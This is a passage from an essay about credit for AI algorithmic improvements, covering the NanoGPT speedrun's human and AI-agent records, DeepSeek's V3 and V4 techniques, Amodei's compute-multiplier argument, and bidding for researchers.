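The contest may even discard good methods. The Yale students tried several optimisers that keep a slow-moving average of past changes, and all of them failed, because a run of fewer than 1,500 steps ends before such an average becomes useful. Fixing the target at 3.28 and the model at 124 million parameters had unintentionally ensured that these optimisers would lose. The students thought some might do better in the contest's second track, where the model is larger and trains for longer.

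### Credit by handle

Some contestants are anonymous in the ordinary sense. In his table, Jordan credits a person known only as Grad62304977 with a share in four records, including record 5, the largest step. Jordan and this person together set three records that account for 28 per cent of the gain up to January 2025. The project's formal citation lists the handle as an author beside people's real names. As in the MathWorks contests, the others know which contestant's work they are using, though they may not know that person's real identity.

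Jordan promised contestants that a new record would let them "vacuum up all the clout", and offered to publicise their results himself. The mine owner John Taylor defended printing engineers' names in *Lean's Engine Reporter* for much the same reason.

Some contributors seem harder to replace than others. Jordan had a part in all nine records from the second to the tenth, which account for 64 per cent of the gain to January 2025. Very few people were competing at first, so others might have found the same improvements, most of which already existed elsewhere. The progress in 2025 is harder to explain this way. The record had stayed near three minutes for months, then fell by about 20 per cent between July and October, and most of the improvements came from a single newcomer.

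*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* ("WR" stands for world record) is by someone who did not work in AI, had no colleagues in the field and had studied language models in spare time for about six months. It lists 16 changes that saved between half a second and 4 seconds each. The writer calls most of them fairly superficial and says that the best way to have a good idea is to have 20 bad ones first and learn from them. One change worked for unknown reasons. The model had 64 adjustable numbers that weighted its various connections, and training ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72. The writer suspects that the chips can then read their memory more efficiently but is not sure.

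A spare-time amateur who improves a record by trial and error, sometimes without knowing why the changes work, is the kind of person Ellul had in mind in 1977. But if such people were interchangeable, it is odd that half a year passed before this one improved the record. The newcomer cannot take all the credit, because other contestants and, for the first time, an AI system were also making improvements in those months, and some new software had become available.

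### What AI agents have contributed

Contestants now include AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run experiments and act on the results. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tests. In each, an agent received the code of one record and had to reproduce the next. In some cases it also received a hint, such as an outline of the program or a description like one in a research paper. Agents built on the best models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

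Four of METR's 77 records, from late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI system together with a human. One made the chips share work better, two sped up low-level calculations, and one changed the training schedule. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate and as imported or adapted, but adds that four records chosen at random from recent human ones would look much the same. One agent, Station, also found that the software had been ignoring one of the model's settings, an error people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much computing the agents used or how closely people directed them.

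METR later ran agents itself, starting from record 78. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer considered about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas usable, but many of them unoriginal.

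To compare the agents with people, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of human work for each 1 per cent of speed, and the interviews indicated that most of this went on ideas that failed. The whole 33-fold gain equals about 350 improvements of 1 per cent, which at that rate would take 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and early improvements must have taken much less work than late ones. At the same rate, the Yale record would have taken about 12 hours, which is hard to believe because three students worked on it and a couple of dozen of their ideas failed.

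Karpathy has used agents in a similar way on nanochat, his small open chatbot. In his "autoresearch" loops, agents work on the training code on their own, and METR lists the resulting speedups among the anecdotal evidence that AI can speed up AI research. A community version called autoresearch@home reached a score of 0.9372 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better. BestHub reports that Recursive's system then reached 0.9109, nearly 3 per cent lower, with less training time. According to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the system proposes an idea, tests it, checks the result and uses what it learns to choose the next experiment. Its speedrun record improved on the previous one by almost 3 per cent, about four times the Yale students' gain. These are a company's claims about its own product, though others can easily check the speedrun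 time.

The best account of how agents search comes from the computing company Prime Intellect, which entered OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in a third track of the contest in the spring of 2026. In this track, the model and the training text are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. They compete to reach the target in the fewest training steps, regardless of training time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents brought the number of steps down to 2,930, against a human best of 2,990. This took about 10,000 runs over two weeks, which the official table of such a contest would show as one new record.

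The agents were good at combining known methods and adjusting settings, but they could not improve on the baseline in a round where Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check. Their best results relied on methods that human contestants had just published. Claude found one crucial method only because the company's staff had restarted it and it then looked at the new submissions. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing.

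By August the human record in that track had fallen from 2,990 steps to 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 unaided runs by 18 models. The best result came from Anthropic's Fable 5, which got from the starting point of 3,290 steps to 2,726 in just under nine days.

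## DeepSeek and the closed laboratories: whose name is on an improvement

Anyone can see who set each speedrun record, because the rules require contestants to publish their code. The companies that train the largest language models don't have to publish theirs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes more than most of its rivals. It releases its models for anyone to use and writes long reports on how it built them, so outsiders can follow how a leading developer's methods change from one model to the next.

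### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek (2024) describes V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek (2026) describes V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts Transformers, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the larger V4 uses 49 billion. The table lists the main techniques and the effects DeepSeek claims for them. The figure for latent attention comes from ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an article and interview from July 2024.

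| Technique | Used in | Origin | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | V2, V3 | DeepSeek | Cuts memory use to 5–13% of standard attention |
| Balancing experts without a penalty | V3, V4 | DeepSeek, refining mixture of experts | Better results than with a penalty alone |
| 8-bit numbers in training | V3 | Earlier work on smaller models | Faster training, less memory |
| Sending data between chips during calculation | V3, V4 | DeepSeek and others | V4's version runs models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast |
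| Compressed attention | V4 | DeepSeek, building on its own earlier designs | With other changes, cuts memory use to 10% of V3.2's on very long texts |
| Constrained hyper-connections | V4 | Refines a 2025 design by others | Steadier training, for 6.7% more time in each training stage |
| Muon | V4 | The NanoGPT speedrun | Faster and steadier training |

Latent attention saves memory when a model generates text. A chatbot produces one token at a time and uses the earlier tokens to produce each new one. To avoid repeating work, the chips store a key and a value for every earlier token in a cache. The key determines how much weight the token gets, and the value is the information that the model averages. In a long conversation, the cache can fill the chips' memory.

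With latent attention, the chips store one short list of numbers per token, from which the model can work out the token's keys and values. For example, in a layer with 32 attention operations, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, standard attention stores 32 × 128 × 2, or 8,192, numbers per token. If the short list has 512 numbers, plus 64 to record the token's position, latent attention stores 576, about 7 per cent as many.

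V4 saves memory mainly by merging the entries it stores for neighbouring tokens. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of attention. The first merges the entries of every four tokens and, in the larger model, uses only the 1,024 merged entries that seem most relevant. The second merges the entries of every 128 tokens and uses them all. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens in full. For a text of a million tokens, the first stores 250,000 merged entries and the second about 7,800, while standard attention would store a million entries.

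At that length, DeepSeek estimates that the larger V4 needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache of V3.2, the previous model. The cache is about 2 per cent of what a common form of attention would need. If both figures are right, V3.2 had already cut the cache about fivefold, and V4 cut it another tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, V4's changes account for roughly 59 per cent of the total saving. But V4 made several changes at once, and one of them, storing most of each entry in 8 bits instead of 16, nearly halved the cache.

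The new way of balancing experts is a smaller change. A router picks a few experts for each token according to their scores. If it keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse at its main job. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustment that affects only the choice:

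choose the experts with the highest (score + adjustment)

After each training step, the adjustment goes down slightly for overloaded experts and up for underused ones. If expert A scores 0.60 with an adjustment of −0.03, and expert B scores 0.58 with none, the router picks B. B's output still gets a weight based on its score of 0.58, so the adjustment affects which expert the router picks but not the weight of its output.

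### Borrowed parts and unexplained fixes

Some of V4's improvements began outside the company. Its version of Muon starts with eight rounds of Jordan's formula, using the same three numbers. DeepSeek then adds two rounds of a gentler formula so that the strengths settle at 1. A strength of 0.70, for example, goes to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

Hyper-connections, which another group introduced in 2025, widen the Transformer's shortcuts past each layer into several channels that the model can mix. When DeepSeek stacked many such layers, training often became unstable. If each layer amplified the numbers passing through it by only 10 per cent, 61 layers would amplify them more than 300-fold. DeepSeek's version prevents this amplification by allowing no negative mixing weights and making the weights in each row and column of the mixing matrix add up to 1.

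The loss also jumped suddenly during V4's training, and the jumps recurred even after a return to an earlier state of the model. DeepSeek's engineers traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers and found two remedies. One capped certain numbers at 10. The other chose experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters, but it made training about 20 per cent slower, so the engineers switched it on only after a jump. DeepSeek calls the principles behind both remedies "insufficiently understood", and says it kept many tried components to reduce risk, which made the design relatively complex. The Cornish engineers had also worked from results without a theory, although DeepSeek's engineers had far better instruments.

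### How latent attention began

In the 2024 interview, the journalist said she had heard that latent attention grew out of a young researcher's personal interest. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, replied that the researcher had summarised the main trends in how attention was developing and then "just thought to design an alternative". The company formed a team, which spent months getting the idea to work.

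Liang's account fits Usher's four steps well. The researcher surveyed what existed, had an idea, and left a long period of critical revision to a group. But the account is a short recollection by the head of the company, who was explaining how well his organisation works. ChinaTalk does not name the researcher, and Liang did not say whether others had been close to the same idea.

The interview is better evidence of how DeepSeek chose what to work on. Liang described research there as bottom-up. Any member of staff could try an idea on the company's chips without asking permission, but management assigned people and computing to the ideas that looked promising. Another AI researcher told the journalist that most companies would have lacked the confidence to approve a new form of attention. If that is right, latent attention depended as much on a manager's willingness to pay for months of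 work as on the researcher. This is hard to reconcile with Ellul's claim that the existing state of technique alone determines what comes next, since other companies had read the same papers.

### Amodei's multipliers

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei treats V3 as part of the steady stream of improvements that he says leading companies find. He calls these improvements, which range from 1.2-fold to 10-fold, compute multipliers. A 2020 paper by his team put the gain from better algorithms at 1.68-fold a year. In January 2025 he guessed that the gain from better algorithms and better use of hardware together was fourfold a year.

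Amodei granted that V3 contained "genuine and impressive innovations", mostly in engineering efficiency, but called its low cost no more than the trend would predict. His reasoning went as follows:

1. Costs fall about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much.
2. V3 was worse than those models, by an amount he put at a factor of two in computation.
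3. A training cost eight times lower would therefore have been normal.

The published costs are too vague to test this. DeepSeek gives 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour, excluding all earlier research and trials. Amodei says only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 times as much as V3, and dividing by his factor of two leaves a gain of 1.8-fold in about a year. If it means $50 million, the gain is 4.5-fold. This range runs from close to the old estimate of 1.68 to above the new one, so V3 is consistent with either rate.

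Comparing DeepSeek's own models gives another rough check. The smaller version of V4 uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens. Six times the parameters times the tokens gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, against 3.3 × 10^24 for V3. Before the later stages of training, the smaller V4 beat V3.2, an updated V3, on 17 of 24 tests. So in about eighteen months, DeepSeek cut the computation by a factor of about 1.3 and got better results on most tests. The true gain is larger because this factor doesn't count the higher scores, but nobody can say how much more computation the older methods would have needed to match them. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, the gain over eighteen months would be about eightfold.

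The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues give some outside support for the sizes of the small and medium multipliers. But the gains they measured shrank when the improvements were combined, so a company that multiplies together the gains from its discoveries may overstate the total.

Amodei lists no discoveries, dates or test results, so outsiders cannot check how often the multipliers occur. He was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which gave him a reason to present DeepSeek's achievement as ordinary. Liang had a different interest but gave equally round numbers. In 2024 he estimated that the best Chinese companies were behind by a factor of two in model design and training and perhaps by another factor of two in data, so they needed four times as much computing power.

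Companies can use the savings from a more efficient method to train better models or to cut prices for customers. Amodei says that companies spend every saving on training better models, because a more capable model is worth so much. DeepSeek, however, passed part of its saving on to customers. In May 2024 it priced V2 at about a seventh of the cost of running Meta's Llama 3 70B, and ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese companies cut their prices in response.

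### Hundreds of names and no names

The Transformer paper has a footnote on what each of its eight contributors did. The V4 report lists about 270 researchers and engineers alphabetically by first name. It marks ten as having left, but does not show who thought of merging tokens.

A reader can trace some of the credit through the references. The method for constraining hyper-connections has its own paper with twenty authors, the first Zhenda Xie and the last Liang. The method for balancing experts has a paper with five authors. But the V4 report describes the idea of choosing experts with an older copy of the parameters without crediting anyone in particular. On this evidence, DeepSeek's larger ideas are most likely to have a short list of authors, while credit for a minor fix is shared among everyone on the report's long list.

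Companies that keep their methods secret reveal less to outsiders about who made each improvement. Suppose an engineer at such a company finds a way to adjust the learning rate that saves 3 per cent of the computation. She trains one model with the change and one without, and shows her colleagues the results. Her name is in the history of the code, and the people who had tried to solve the same problem know that she succeeded. Her managers decide to use the change in the next model and may promote her for it. The company releases the model without mentioning the change.

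When a closed laboratory keeps an improvement secret, the public knows neither who made it nor that it exists. The refinery researchers whom Enos studied also lost the credit to their employers, but the patents still described what they had invented. Secrecy also makes small improvements harder to measure. Outside researchers can remove or revert only published components, so any estimate based on ablations leaves out the secret ones.

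Liang said that DeepSeek loses nothing by releasing its work openly, that technical people take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage. He thought the lasting advantage was the team and what it had learned. Openness may also help DeepSeek recruit, as it helped the Cornish mines attract good engineers. Liang was describing his own company, though, and had reason to make its policy sound attractive.

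### What employers will pay for one person

Since 2025 AI companies have bid against one another for individual researchers. In June of that year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was complaining about a competitor, so the figure may be exaggerated, but companies do not compete like this for people they think they can easily replace. This bidding does not fit Ellul's view that technicians are interchangeable wherever the resources exist.

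High pay is weaker evidence than it seems that a researcher is hard to replace, because a large computing budget makes even a short delay expensive. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on training and a researcher finds a 1.2-fold improvement. The company can now get the same results for $833 million, saving $167 million a year. If somebody else would have found the improvement six months later, she has still saved the company about $83 million, which could justify a huge salary even if she is quite replaceable in the long run.

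Secrecy also raises researchers' pay. A researcher who changes employers knows which methods worked and, just as usefully, which ones failed after months of expensive trials. The new employer is therefore paying partly for knowledge that the old one did not publish, and another member of the same team might have brought most of it.

Liang's description of his staff supports Ellul a little more. Asked about the "inscrutable wizards" that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had seen behind V2, he said there were none. The team consisted mostly of recent graduates of top Chinese universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, and people a few years into their careers. ChinaTalk takes this as a sign that algorithms differ from chipmaking, where newcomers need years of experience before they can contribute much. Even so, DeepSeek chose its graduates carefully, for curiosity and passion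 as well as training, and Liang said China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. Ellul's claim that anyone can do the job "provided he is trained to it" leaves out this selection for curiosity and passion.

### AI systems among the engineers

Some of the engineers who improve these models now use the models to do so. In the speedrun, anybody can rerun and time the code an AI agent has written, but inside a company, the people who measure the agent's contribution usually work for the company that made it.

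DeepSeek surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers, all of whom used V4 for programming in their daily work. Of these, 52 per cent said it was ready to be their default coding model, 39 per cent leaned towards yes and fewer than 9 per cent said no. They also reported trivial mistakes, misreadings of vague instructions and occasional overthinking. The survey left out anyone who had tried V4 and given up on it, and employees may be reluctant to criticise their company's main product. It recorded preferences, so it does not show how much faster the work went.

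The company also built a test from its own work. More than 50 engineers supplied about 200 difficult tasks, such as adding features, fixing errors and reorganising code, and DeepSeek kept 30 of them after checking their quality. V4 passed 67 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between V4 and Opus 4.5 is one task. DeepSeek chose the tasks and wrote the scoring rules, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without its private code.

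All of these tasks came from an engineer who had already decided what needed doing. In Liang's account of latent attention, that kind of work filled the months after a researcher had proposed a new design and the company had agreed to pay for a team. An agent that writes the code faster would shorten those months and make it easier to try an unpromising idea, but the test did not measure whether V4 could propose a design or judge whether one deserved the company's chips.
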